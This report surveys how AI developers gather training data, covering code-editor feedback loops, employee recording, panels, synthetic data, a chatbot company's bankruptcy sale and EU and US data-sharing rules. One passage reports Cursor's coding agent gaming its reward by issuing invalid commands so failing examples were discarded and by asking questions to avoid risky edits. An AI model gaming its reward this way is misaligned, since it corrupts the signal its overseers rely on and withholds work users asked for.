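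These promises may not cover what an assistant processes when it opens a private file. GitHub says it won't train on private repositories (collections of code) "at rest". But if a developer opens a private file while using Copilot, GitHub can train on the code that Copilot processes unless the developer opts out. Google draws a similar distinction. In one example, an employee had Gemini find the family minivan's licence plate in a photo. Google doesn't train on the photo directly, but it may train on the question and the reply after filtering or obscuring personal details. It says it wants the model to learn how to find a licence plate number on request, not the number itself. Techlicious adds that Google may also train on how Gemini formulates its answers. As people let assistants open more of their files, more private material enters sessions that companies can train on, even if the rules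 for stored files stay the same.

### What code editors learn from a rejected suggestion

Programmers who use an AI code editor constantly judge its work. The editor suggests the next few lines, and the programmer presses Tab to accept them or keeps typing to reject them.

GitHub already had a great deal of code when it began building a model to predict a programmer's next edit, but that code was the wrong kind of data. GitHub tried training on pull requests, the finished sets of changes that developers submit for review. It reports that the resulting model did worse than an ordinary language model and often made no edits to unfinished code. Pull requests show the final version of the code but leave out the order of the edits, the abandoned attempts and the moments when no edit was the right choice.

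GitHub then recorded the editing sessions of volunteers inside the company, and training on these recordings produced the first model to beat the ordinary ones. A smaller set of carefully chosen edits worked better than a larger, less selective one. For further training, GitHub used a large language model to grade the suggestions instead of relying on users' reactions, and it kept updating the grading criteria as it found new kinds of bad suggestions.

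Cursor, a code editor launched by a startup called Anysphere, used the reactions directly. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a simplified version of the reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability p, then

expected reward for showing it = 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

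Cursor trains the model itself to decide when to show a suggestion. Training makes the model more likely to repeat what earned a positive reward and less likely to repeat what earned a negative one, in proportion to the size of the reward. The reward for one accepted suggestion offsets the penalty for three rejected ones, so showing a suggestion raises the expected reward only when the chance of acceptance is above 25 percent. In 2022, GitHub Copilot used a separate filter that scored each suggestion using 11 features and hid it if the score was below 15 percent.

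The new model came out in September 2025, according to C# Corner's *Cursor Improves Tab Suggestions with Reinforcement Learning* (2025). It made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. The table compares these changes with those in three GitHub releases from the same year. The last column multiplies the two changes, assuming both models had equally many chances to make a suggestion.

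| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Accepted suggestions, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub, April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| GitHub, May | −18.8% | +23.2% | No change |
| Cursor, September | −21% | +28% | +1% |
| GitHub, November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

In the last three releases, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before and had fewer bad ones to ignore. This is an improvement, but a smaller one than a 28 percent rise in the acceptance rate implies. GitHub also found that optimising heavily for acceptance could favour short, simple suggestions, and Cursor's full reward takes the size of a suggestion into account.

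The table also shows that GitHub improved its model about as much as Cursor did, using volunteers and an AI grader instead of live user reactions. The companies started from different models, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that accept-and-reject data are one of several good ways to improve a model. For a different Copilot feature, which completes code at the cursor, GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that the acceptance rate rose 12 percent and that programmers accepted and kept 20 percent more suggested text. The training used nearly 10 million repositories of public and internal code, synthetic examples and rewards for properties such as whether the code compiles.

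GitHub nevertheless concluded that real interactions help. After adding data from Microsoft employees, it saw "meaningful improvements", including higher acceptance rates in several programming languages, but it gave no figures. Its policy of training on individual customers' sessions took effect only in April 2026. A startup had therefore been learning from its customers' reactions for at least seven months before GitHub, with its millions of Copilot users, introduced this policy.

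### How much feedback does a coding tool need?

Cursor's method needs fresh data because it estimates how well the current model behaves, and last month's user reactions were to a different model. The team took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next step. Cursor handles more than 400 million requests a day, or about 33 million in two hours. A startup with a thousandth of that traffic would need 83 days to collect as many, and if it updated its model during that time, much of the data would come from an outdated version.

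Nobody has published how few requests would be enough, and the startup might manage with smaller, noisier updates. Testing a model takes far less data. To tell an acceptance rate of 25 percent from 26 percent, a company needs roughly 30,000 suggestions from each model, which the small startup could collect in days. The method is also public. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open project that rebuilt the loop with a modified editor plugin. It counts a suggestion as accepted if the user presses Tab, and as rejected if the user makes other edits or lets ten seconds pass.

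Cursor later applied live feedback to Composer, its coding agent, which edits files and runs commands by itself. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a training cycle that takes about five hours and turns billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from user sessions into rewards. In a live test on Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28 percent more often, and users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. If 80 of 100 edits had stayed before, about 82 would stay afterwards.

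The agent also learned to exploit flaws in its reward. Cursor at first threw out any example containing an invalid command, so the agent avoided bad scores by issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later, because it couldn't lose points for code it never wrote, it began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits. The engineers noticed that it was editing less and changed the reward. A startup that copies the method needs staff to watch for this behavior, as well as users.

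*Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that in a 2026 comparison, Cursor's Composer 2.5 came close to the best coding agents from larger AI companies and cost $0.44 per task in its faster mode, compared with $4.14 for a version of Claude at its most expensive setting. Larger companies have since released stronger models, and the comparison doesn't show how much of Composer's quality came from live feedback rather than Cursor's other methods.

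### Recordings of people using computers

An agent that fills in forms or books travel has to operate software designed for people. A recording of a person using such software, such as an employee filing a taxi receipt in an expenses program, provides a series of training examples. The features of each example are the screen image, the actions so far and a description of the task. The label is the next action, such as "click the menu marked Category".

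The recording often lacks the description because people don't usually say what they are about to do, so a person has to write it afterwards or another model has to infer it. Imitation is also unreliable on long tasks. If an agent makes the right choice 98 percent of the time and any mistake makes the task fail, it finishes a 50-step task only 36 percent of the time. An agent that can practise, and is rewarded when the receipt ends up in the right place, can also learn to recover from its mistakes.

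Meta tried to collect such recordings from its own staff. In April 2026 it announced the Model Capability Initiative, which logged keystrokes, mouse movements and clicks on work computers. The program covered American staff and also took screenshots, according to Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026). Meta said its models still lacked basic skills such as choosing from dropdown menus and needed "real examples of how people actually use" computers (Toohey, *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*, 2026).

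Employees at first had no way to opt out, and more than 1,800 of them signed a petition against the program. They worried it would capture passwords and immigration documents, and some feared it would train their replacements. In June Meta let them pause the recording for up to 30 minutes or ask for an exemption. Stan (2026) reports in *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* that Meta suspended the program later that month because the recordings were exposed inside the company. An engineer had found that people across Meta could open the recordings, which included private conversations.

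Meta did record its employees to train AI, as reported, but it is unknown whether it trained a model on the recordings. According to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026), the program was still suspended in September and Meta had not explained how it had used the data. In October, Token Runner found that accounts of its use contradicted each other.

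Meta has records of what billions of people do in its apps, yet it still had to collect data from scratch on how people use a computer. Microsoft is closer to that data because it makes Windows, but the optional diagnostic reports contain only some clicks. Its Recall feature takes frequent screenshots, but Microsoft says they stay on the user's PC. A startup can ask its employees or paid volunteers to record their work, as Meta did, although it would have fewer of them and they might use a narrower range of software.

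A company that doesn't own an operating system can also build a capable computer-use agent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer tasks, and took about 40 minutes per task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 percent and took about 75 minutes. The scores don't show what OpenAI trained on, and OpenAI can spend far more on demonstrations than a startup can.

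### Will connected agents start a new feedback loop?

People now connect agents to their mail, calendars and files, which could produce new kinds of records. Suppose the commuter asks an agent to book a dentist. The agent emails the clinic, accepts a time on Thursday and moves a meeting to make room. The commuter moves the meeting back and asks for a Friday appointment instead. Only the company running the agent sees the whole episode, including the correction.

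These are the negotiations that x.ai's founder said Google's mail archive lacked, and a company that runs a popular agent now collects them continuously. If corrections make the agent better, and a better agent persuades more people to connect their accounts, the leader's advantage grows, as in Prüfer and Schottmüller's model. This doesn't necessarily favour today's platforms. Google's stored email is mostly context that an agent reads to serve one person, and people can also connect a Gmail account to some rival assistants. The training data comes from the agent's sessions, so it goes to whichever company people trust with the task.

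The counterargument is that companies can create this experience themselves. A developer can build a fake inbox, a fake calendar and a fake clinic, let the agent attempt the booking 10,000 times, and have a program check whether the appointment landed in a free slot. The developer can also buy demonstrations from people who book appointments for a living. Support for this view comes partly from Cursor, even though it has an incentive to promote live data. Jackson and colleagues say that training Cursor's Composer in simulated coding environments "has worked very well", and they measured further gains of about 2 to 3 percent from live feedback.

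They also identify the weak point in the reply, that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. A simulated calendar can show whether a slot was free, but not whether the commuter would rather have kept the meeting. The dispute therefore depends on why agents fail. If they mostly fail at the work itself, practice on simulated tasks, which a startup can buy or build, should fix the problem. If they mostly misjudge what people want, companies with many users have an advantage that is hard to reproduce. Hong tested six leading models on real tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard the organisation sets for its employees, so agents still have much to learn, whether about the work or about what people want.

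Two things could weaken the loop. First, agents are taking on longer tasks, so users give fewer verdicts. A programmer who reviews an edit every ten minutes gives 48 verdicts in an eight-hour day, while one who checks a four-hour job gives two. Cursor's engineers expect the rarer verdicts to be clearer, because the user judges a complete result. A person running many agents at once would also give more of them. Second, much of the most valuable work happens inside businesses, whose data the main AI companies don't train on by default.

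That second limit gives specialist companies an opportunity. Cursor's engineers are exploring ways to adapt Composer to particular organisations by training on the reactions of each organisation's employees. A startup that runs booking agents for dental clinics could ask its customers for permission to do the same. It would then see which appointments receptionists change and why, while the provider of a general assistant with a billion users might see very few of those corrections.

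## What can a startup use instead?

A startup that books appointments for dental clinics can learn from its customers' corrections. To get records of what people do outside its product, a startup can pay volunteers, buy from brokers or query a platform's interface. It can also make do with fewer records by starting from a pretrained model or generating artificial data. Occasionally it can buy a failed company that already has the records.

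### The startup's own users

A narrow product gives a startup few records, but nearly all of them concern the same task. Suppose 200 clinics use a startup's booking agent, and receptionists at each one correct 20 of the agent's bookings a day. In 250 working days the startup collects a million corrections. A situation that comes up once in 10,000 corrections then appears about 100 times.

The startup has to find the clinics while its agent is still poor, and it will probably have to charge them less. Some clinics will refuse to let it train on their records. The corrections also do little to improve a model at other kinds of work, so a startup that moves on to law firms starts again almost from zero.

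Investors seem to favour startups that have their own data. Bessen, Impink and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Data for AI Startup Growth*, contacted 2,517 AI startups and got 325 replies. Their main analysis compares 150 startups, matched so that those with and without proprietary data were similar in age, size and location. Proprietary data means records that a startup holds and collected to develop its products, and 56 percent of the startups used some. Startups with proprietary data were 23 percentage points more likely than those without it to have had their funding grow faster from 2019 onwards than before.

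The link was strong among the 61 startups that called owning data a major advantage in their market, but Bessen and colleagues found no link among the 59 that didn't. The link was also weaker for startups that combined their own data with data from customers. That finding may not apply to the dental startup, because the survey's "customer data" included anything customers supplied, which they could also give to a competitor. Corrections that people make inside the startup's product are harder for a competitor to get.

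Bessen and colleagues couldn't rule out that well-funded startups find it easier to acquire data. Funding also measures investors' beliefs rather than the quality of a model. TechCrunch asked 20 venture capitalists what gives an AI startup an edge, and more than half named the quality or rarity of its data, according to Slashdot's *VCs Say AI Companies Need Proprietary Data To Stand Out*. An investor who believes this will fund startups with good or rare data even if their models are no better. Founders seem less sure. *Understanding How Startups Use AI* (2025) reports that about 37 percent of the startups surveyed rated training data as most important.

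### Panels and brokers

A panel is a group of people who let a company record what they do, usually in return for money or a free app. The company can use an app with the usage access permission on Android, or a browser extension on a computer. The extension can read the address of every page a person visits, which shows what they searched for and which result they opened. A browser panel can therefore collect click-and-query data from Google without Google's help, as Cliqz did.

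In 2019 TechCrunch reported that Facebook was paying people aged 13 to 35 up to $20 a month to install a research app that monitored their phones. A startup paying $20 a month to 677 people, the number whose logs trained Fan and Liu's app predictor, would spend about $13,500 a month. A panel of a million people, which might include a few users of an obscure app, would cost $20 million a month.

People who join a panel aren't typical. Suppose half the population is under 35, and 40 percent of younger people and 10 percent of older people use a certain app. Then 25 percent of the population uses it, but a panel that is 80 percent under 35 would give a figure of 34 percent. The company can correct this by giving each older member more weight. But suppose 10 percent of people of every age use a coupon app, while 30 percent of those who would join a panel for a gift card use it. Weighting by age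 doesn't help, because younger and older members are both more likely to use the app than other people their age. A model trained on this panel would overestimate everyone's interest in coupons.

A startup that openly asks people to join a data panel will recruit fewer of them than some companies have by being vague about their panels. In 2020 BuzzFeed News reported that Sensor Tower, which sells app statistics, had collected data through VPN and ad-blocking apps without making clear that it owned them. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered the antivirus company Avast to pay $16.5 million for selling browsing records after promising to protect people from tracking.

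Data brokers sell ready-made profiles, which are cheaper but often inaccurate. *How Effective Is Third-Party Consumer Profiling?* (Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield, 2019) tested more than 90 audiences from 19 brokers and found that the profiles improved the chance of finding someone with a given trait by between 0 and 77 percent on average, compared with picking people at random. Such profiles might be good enough for advertisers, but they would often be wrong as training labels.

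Companies also license data, and AI labs have made deals worth up to hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2025), in *The Economics of AI Training Data*. They point out that data are nonrival, meaning one company's use doesn't use them up. A seller can therefore sell the same records to a startup's competitors unless the startup pays extra for exclusive rights, so bought data can help the startup catch up but will rarely put it ahead of them.

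### A platform's interface

An application programming interface, or API, lets one company's software request results from another's. Lei, Chen and Sen (2026), in *Trade-Offs in Leveraging External Data Capabilities*, give the full results of the Chinese search experiment, which measured what such access is worth to a newcomer. The newcomer was a large technology company that had recently added search to its mobile app. When someone typed a query, the app suggested ways to complete it:

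1. The company picked about 100 candidate phrases from its own collection.
2. It sent the query, without any other information about the user, to the country's leading search engine, which returned its own candidates for a fee.
3. The company's ranking model estimated how likely the user was to click each candidate, and the app showed roughly the best ten.

For 108 days in 2021, the company skipped the second step for half of 2.39 million users. These users clicked on suggestions 4.6 percent less often. Lei and colleagues also estimated that each 10 percent drop in clicks on suggestions cuts clicks on the top search result by 1.85 percent, so losing access reduced those clicks by a little under 1 percent. Most of the loss came from popular topics, though an earlier draft, *The Value of External Data for Digital Platforms* (2023), found a similar loss for niche ones.

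Losing access led to a loss of 8 to 9 percent in the first three weeks and about 4 percent by the end. Lei and colleagues ruled out several other explanations for why the loss shrank, such as users getting used to worse suggestions, and concluded that the company's own system had improved. Without the leader's phrases on the screen, users clicked more on the company's own phrases, and its system learned from those clicks. For queries a user had entered before, the loss shrank by about 85 percent.

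The company couldn't learn as much from the leader's phrases because it had no stored information about them to train on. Contracts can also forbid learning from a leader's output. Lei and colleagues quote OpenAI's terms, which ban customers from using its output to build a competing product.

In a second, one-day experiment, the company ranked the leader's phrases lower for some users and removed them for others. Ranking them lower cut clicks by 3.6 percent, and removing them cut clicks by 6.4 percent. A newcomer could therefore rank the leader's phrases lower to keep part of their benefit while collecting more clicks on its own suggestions.

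This would be much harder for a small startup. The group without access had about 1.2 million users, so a startup with 12,000 similar users would need almost 30 years to collect as many searches. It would depend on the interface for much longer, and the platform can raise the price or withdraw access. Google restricted its own autocomplete interface in 2015. Courts and regulators can order a platform to give access, but a startup can't count on that.

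### Pretrained models

A pretrained model has already learned from data that someone else collected, so a startup needs only enough examples to adapt it. For example, a model trained from scratch to sort film reviews into positive and negative has to learn from the labelled reviews that "dull" and "tedious" mean similar things, whereas a pretrained model has already learned this from a large amount of other text and needs the labels only to learn the sorting task. Howard and Ruder (2018), in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, found that a pretrained model with 100 labelled film reviews did as well as one trained from scratch on ten times as many.

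Newer models can learn much harder tasks from few examples. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues trained an open model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 questions with worked answers, mostly in maths and science. The number of competition maths problems it solved rose from 8 to 17 out of 30, though some of the gain came from making the model reason for longer. The team had chosen the 1,000 examples from a set of 59,000, and training on the whole set gave a similar result.

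The worked answers came from one of Google's models, so a startup using this method would save on data partly by relying on a larger company. Even so, a small team could now train a model this way for very little money. Anyone can download many strong models, and the training in *s1* took less than half an hour on 16 graphics chips.

Pretraining on text helps less when the answer isn't in any text. A language model can probably tell that a video is about bread, but not whether a particular commuter will watch it to the end. In Meta's tests, a model that learned from users' behaviour found the right item about three times as often as one that used only the items' content. Fan and Liu showed that a next-app predictor trained on other people's logs carries over better, but somebody still had to collect those logs. A startup's competitors can download the same pretrained model, so it narrows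 the gap with a platform without giving the startup a lead.

### Synthetic data

Synthetic data are artificial records that a company generates to stand in for collected ones. Two law professors, Michal Gal and Orla Lynskey, argued in 2024 that they would make it easier for newcomers to compete. Cofone, Strandburg and Tilmes (2026), in *Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law*, summarise the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

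1. Large companies keep their market power partly because newcomers can't collect similar data.
2. Synthetic data can replace some collected data, or enlarge a dataset that would otherwise be too small.
3. Newcomers can therefore compete with fewer collected records. Large companies gain less from having started first, and have less reason to buy others for their data.
4. Laws that force companies to share data may become unnecessary in some markets.

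Cofone and colleagues accept parts of this but think the second step depends on how a company makes the data. They distinguish three methods, which the table illustrates mostly with examples from earlier sections.

| Kind | What the company starts from | Example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformed | Collected records, altered to hide individuals | Telenor's synthetic logins | It loses detail and may still expose unusual people |
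| Augmented | Collected records, plus assumptions about what is missing | Extra app logs modelled on those of 100 volunteers | It repeats the gaps and errors of the small sample |
| Simulated | Rules or general knowledge, with no direct use of collected records | Games of Go, or a fake clinic with a fake calendar | The rules may be wrong |

A startup can simulate games of Go as well as Google can, because everyone knows the rules. Cofone and colleagues agree that simulation can lower barriers in such fields, and give image generation as another example. But it is harder to simulate what people will click or buy, because there are no reliable rules for it.

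For behaviour like that, a startup would have to augment its own records, and Cofone and colleagues doubt that this would help much. In their simplified example, three data points could lie on a line, a parabola or a triangle, and the extra points a company generates depend on which shape it assumes. Similarly, if none of a startup's 100 volunteers has an app for managing nurses' shifts, a program that uses their logs to simulate 10,000 more people cannot show when nurses open it.

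Their main objection is that a large company can use the same techniques with better data. It has more examples of rare cases to build on, and it can use its records to work out more accurate rules for a simulation. Real records of rare cases may even become more valuable, because models trained too heavily on synthetic data can lose the rare cases altogether, a problem known as model collapse. Companies also often merge to get a different kind of data, which they can't generate themselves because they have never recorded it.

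This objection is strongest for augmented data, which multiplies what each company already has. Simulated examples can add the same amount to both companies' data, which narrows the gap between them. Cofone and colleagues also expect that a small company will rarely be able to collect so much real data that having more would not matter, but they offer no measurements and call the question empirical. They may be too pessimistic about some tasks, since Yandex's basic music recommenders did about as well with 10,000 users as with a million.

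### Buying a failed company

Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) reports that its models, training datasets and users' private conversations were for sale. A buyer could get years of people's reactions to a chatbot without attracting any users of its own.

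On 14 November, Character.AI chose a $10 million opening bid from Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company that had existed for one day (Hong, 2026, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*). Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer secret, but the judge made it reveal that the backer was the investment firm Octave Advisors (Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*).

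The same bidder won the auction in early December with a bid of over $32 million in cash and other consideration, according to the company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The cash part is $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). If the court approves the sale at a hearing on 7 and 8 December, the buyer will get the brand, the apps, the AI models and the users' information.

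Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia oppose the sale of Character.AI users' data, which they say the company had promised never to sell (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*). Hong reports that the data cover more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million that belong to minors, and contain internet addresses and risk scores as well as chats. The attorneys general object that the proposed terms set no meaningful limits on how the buyer could use, keep or resell the data. An earlier group of 39 states and the District had set nine conditions, but a draft contract left out all of them (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*).

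Character.AI replied that it isn't selling data to a data buyer, because the new owner will keep the service running and users need their chat histories. It said it won't transfer the accounts or data of users under 18. That removes about a tenth of the American accounts, but probably not those of children who gave a false age. The attorneys general also object to the sale of chats that people wrote as minors, since some of those people will have turned 18. And if Character.AI trained its models on minors' chats, the buyer still gets what the models learned from them. Jones wants the court to pause the sale until it knows how the company built its models and whether it had the right to use the data.

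Without the minors' accounts, $32 million comes to about $1.70 for each American account, including the models and the brand, which is a low price for so much data. A startup could afford this more easily than a large panel, but it would also take on the legal disputes and the cost of running the service. Chats with invented companions would help it build another companion app but would be much less useful for building a booking agent.

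Buyers can also agree to limit how they use the data. Bloomberg Law's *23andMe Co-Founder, Former CEO Wins Auction for Genetic Data* (2025) reports that when the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt, its co-founder and a non-profit research institute won the auction for its customers' DNA data with a $305 million bid. They agreed to new limits on how the data could be used.

### Behaviour that outsiders haven't seen

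Suppose a startup wants to know which results people on one street clicked this evening after searching for "night bus 14". Only a panel can record those clicks directly, and only if one of its members made the search. If 300 people searched and the panel includes one person in 10,000, there is a 97 percent chance that it recorded none of their clicks.

A search interface returns rankings influenced by users' clicks, but not the clicks themselves. A pretrained model provides general knowledge about buses, and a simulation reflects only its designers' assumptions, so neither can supply users' latest clicks. A bankruptcy sale can transfer behavioural data that no outsider has seen, as with Character.AI's chats, but the companies with the largest search and phone logs are unlikely to go bankrupt soon.

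A startup's own users also produce records that outsiders, including the large platforms, haven't seen. For example, a dental scheduling startup could record which appointments receptionists move and why, which Google can't learn from its search log. But those records wouldn't help the startup rank search results.

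## Which laws and court orders limit the platforms or open their data?

Governments can order a platform to share its records, or limit what the platform does with them. The European Union does both under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), whose main duties took effect in March 2024. In the United States, a court has ordered Google to share search data with competitors, but Google is appealing. When the judge last ruled on the timing, in May 2026, the sharing was still months away.

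### What the DMA stops platforms from doing

The DMA applies to gatekeepers, the very large platforms that the European Commission, the EU's executive, has designated. They include Google's parent company Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft. Most of its duties apply only to particular services these companies run, such as Google Search, Android or Instagram.

A gatekeeper needs a user's consent before it combines personal data from one of these services with data from its other services or from other companies. It also needs consent to sign the user in to another service in order to combine data. If the user refuses, the company can't ask again for the same purpose for a year. In April 2025 the Commission fined Meta €200 million because, for part of 2024, it made Europeans either pay for Facebook and Instagram or let it combine their data for advertising.

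The consent rule seems aimed at profiles of individual people, which a shared model doesn't need. In 2025 a German consumer group asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop Meta from training AI on public posts from Facebook and Instagram. The court refused, taking the preliminary view that putting posts from two services into one training set doesn't combine data about any individual user. The ruling came in an urgent proceeding, and another court might disagree. If the court's reading holds, the rule restricts personalisation and ad targeting much more than training.

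The DMA also bars a gatekeeper from competing with its business users by using non-public data that they or their customers generate on its platform. Google would probably break this rule if it studied TikTok's usage today to plan a rival, as it reportedly did with Android Lockbox, because app developers are business users of Android. The ban should cover using the data to train a competing model as well as to brief executives. It is hard to enforce, though, because outsiders can find few traces of a chart shown in a meeting.

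Two other rules give outsiders access to platform data. Business users can get the data that they and their customers generate on the platform, including personal data if the customers agree. A shop on Amazon's marketplace can therefore learn who viewed its own products, but not who viewed a competitor's. Users can also transfer their own data to another company, continuously and free of charge. A startup could ask 5,000 volunteers to send it their Google search histories, which would give it a panel without a browser extension, though the volunteers would be as untypical as those on any other panel.

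| Kind of record | The DMA rule that matters most | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Google must share anonymised data with rival engines | Rivals can train on some of it |
| App usage | No use of developers' non-public data to compete with them | Less spying on new apps, but no general log for startups |
| Device telemetry | Consent before personal data move to other services | Small, since most telemetry serves the device itself |
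| Sign-in | Consent before signing someone in to combine data | Harder to link one person's activity |
| Feed and advertising | Consent before adding data from other sites | Fewer purchases to train ad models on |
| Content and chats | Users can take their data elsewhere | A startup can learn a new user's tastes sooner |

Britain and Japan have similar but narrower rules. Under a 2024 law, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority can write rules for individual companies, and it has designated Google in search and both Apple and Google in mobile platforms. In June 2026 Google came under an order to let users send their search data to authorised companies such as rewards platforms, according to *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data* (Schwartz, 2026). Japan's smartphone law, fully in force since December 2025, forbids Apple and Google from using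 other developers' non-public app data to compete with them and requires data portability.

### Google's search data in Europe

Search is the only area where the DMA makes a gatekeeper give rivals records of everyone's behaviour. Almost no companies accepted Google's first offer of this data. According to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, the offer left out between 90 and 100 percent of unique queries and excluded AI chatbots that search the web. After two years of talks, the Commission set the terms itself in a decision of 16 July 2026.

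To qualify, a company must run a search engine, or a chatbot with a search function, that had at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU over the past year. It must also have offered search in the EU for two years, or be less than two years old and have raised more than €50 million. Companies under EU sanctions can't apply, nor can those controlled by a country the EU considers a serious security risk. An independent auditor must approve each company's safeguards before it gets the data, again within six months, and then every year.

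A well-funded new chatbot can meet these conditions, but a five-person startup with 10,000 users can't. A three-year-old company that added search last year seems to fail both age tests, however many users it has.

For each search, Google must share the query, its language, the device type, the results shown and their positions, and what the user did with them. This data is much like a reduced version of Glue. Google does not have to share its algorithms. Recipients can use the data to train ranking models, correct spelling, choose which pages to index, and find pages for a chatbot to draw on.

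Companies that receive Google's search data can't use it to train general-purpose AI models, profile consumers, improve advertising or copy Google's results wholesale. The ban on general-purpose training may not hurt AI companies much, since Google chose not to pre-train Gemini on this kind of data. It could still cause difficulty for a company that wants one model to both rank pages and chat. Modern ranking models are language models too, so the company would probably have to use separate models for the two tasks.

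Google can charge what the sharing costs it plus a limited return on capital. It can add a further margin only in exceptional cases, and never for small and medium-sized companies. Part of the fee is an equal share of Google's one-off cost of preparing the dataset, divided by the number of companies that have started an audit or qualified by the cut-off. If that cost were €4 million, each company would pay €800,000 if there were five of them and €200,000 if there were 20. Companies that join later pay the same share.

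Google had until November 2026 to finish the dataset and has until January 2027 to set the price. Each recipient can then have the data for up to five years.

### Hiding the people who searched

Releasing search logs can expose people's identities even when their names are removed. In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches for researchers, with each user's name replaced by a number. Reporters from *The New York Times* identified a woman in Georgia because all her searches carried the same number and included her town and relatives with her surname.

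The European Commission requires Google to alter the data in three main steps:

1. Google removes usernames, internet addresses and exact times, so that nobody can readily tell which searches came from the same person. This is meant to prevent what happened with AOL.
2. Google deletes searches that are unusually long or contain rare terms, such as most people's full names, passwords and street addresses. A footballer as famous as Kylian Mbappé can stay.
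3. Google makes the remaining details vaguer, or deletes searches, until every user shares a location, device type and language with a large enough group.

The last step is called k-anonymity. A dataset has it if each person's descriptive details match those of at least k − 1 other people, and here k is 1,000. Suppose 1,400 people in the commuter's town search in French on phones, and 60 do so on tablets. Google can label the phone searches with the name of the town. It can't do this for the tablet searches, because someone who knew the commuter owned a tablet could narrow the searches down to 60 people. If the surrounding region has 2,300 French-speaking tablet users, Google can label those searches with the region instead. If the whole country had only 300, Google would have to drop the language or the device type, or delete the searches.

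The Commission says 95 percent of users will be in groups of at least 29,000, which is above the minimum. But k-anonymity hides only who made a search. A query that includes the user's own name and illness would identify them in a group of any size, so deleting rare terms matters at least as much as group size.

Google says the protection isn't good enough. In September 2026 it appealed the decision, and a separate one about Android, to the EU's General Court. Nick Fox, a senior Google executive, said that people ask a search engine things they wouldn't ask a spouse or a doctor, and that hackers could steal the queries once they left Google's data centres (Schwartz quotes the interview). He also said that most of the recipients wouldn't be European. Such an appeal doesn't automatically suspend the decision.

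Google gains commercially from keeping the data, but sharing it does carry a real risk, because nobody can recall a leaked copy. The Commission addresses this partly through contracts that require recipients to keep the data in a sealed-off environment, bar them from linking it to other datasets or trying to identify anyone, and limit how long they can hold it. The Commission also concedes that the dataset will contain personal data about people whom users searched for, so EU privacy law still applies.

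### Is the shared data too thin?

DuckDuckGo complained in 2024 that Google's first version of the data left out about 99 percent of queries, including the rare ones that a small engine most needs. The July terms should be a large improvement because they target rare *terms* more than rare queries. Only three people may have searched for "night bus 14 Sunday diversion" last month, but the query can pass the filter because all its words are common. A rule that deleted rare queries would remove it.

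The data will still be weakest for rare, local and fresh queries, where Google is strongest. Under the European terms, the shared data leaves out long queries and rare names, gives less precise locations, and arrives at least seven days after each search. A search engine can't use a week-old click to rank pages about a train strike this morning. Because Google unlinks each user's searches, a recipient also can't see that someone searched for "night bus", didn't find what they wanted, and tried "night bus 14" a minute later.

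The dataset still includes click counts, which are what improved Cliqz's results for rare queries. It is therefore probably worth a lot to a small search engine but little to Bing. Its value depends on the share of rare queries that pass the filter, and no outsider has published a measurement of that share. Google must give applicants test samples, including one small sample of real data available without passing an audit.

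### What the US court ordered

The American order, by contrast, was meant to take away what Google had gained from its illegal default contracts. For each dataset, the judge therefore asked whether Google's lead came from its extra users and whether sharing the data would help competition.

| Dataset | Decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Glue | Share at least twice | It is mostly a raw record of what users did |
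| Search logs behind RankEmbed | Share at least twice | Google built a quality lead on them |
| Facts about pages in the index | Share once | They help rivals build an index of their own |
| Advertising data | Don't share | The request was too broad, with too little proof that it would help |
| Training data for Gemini | Don't share | Gemini had no distinct lead over other chatbots |

The index data consist of page addresses, the dates Google first found and last visited each page, a spam score and the device type. They don't include the pages themselves, so a recipient still has to crawl those itself. Google also keeps the scores human raters gave to results.

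Two deliveries are far fewer than the European feed offers. Mehta wanted more than one because training data go stale, but the judgment lasts six years, and a recipient with only two sets would spend much of that time working with old click data. He saw the data as a start for competitors, which would then have to invest in their own technology. Google's economist, Kevin Murphy, had argued that repeated sharing for up to ten years would weaken Google's incentive to innovate, because rivals would share the returns. The government's economist, Tasneem Chipty, replied that stronger rivals would force Google to keep improving. Mehta mostly sided with Chipty but reduced the number of deliveries.

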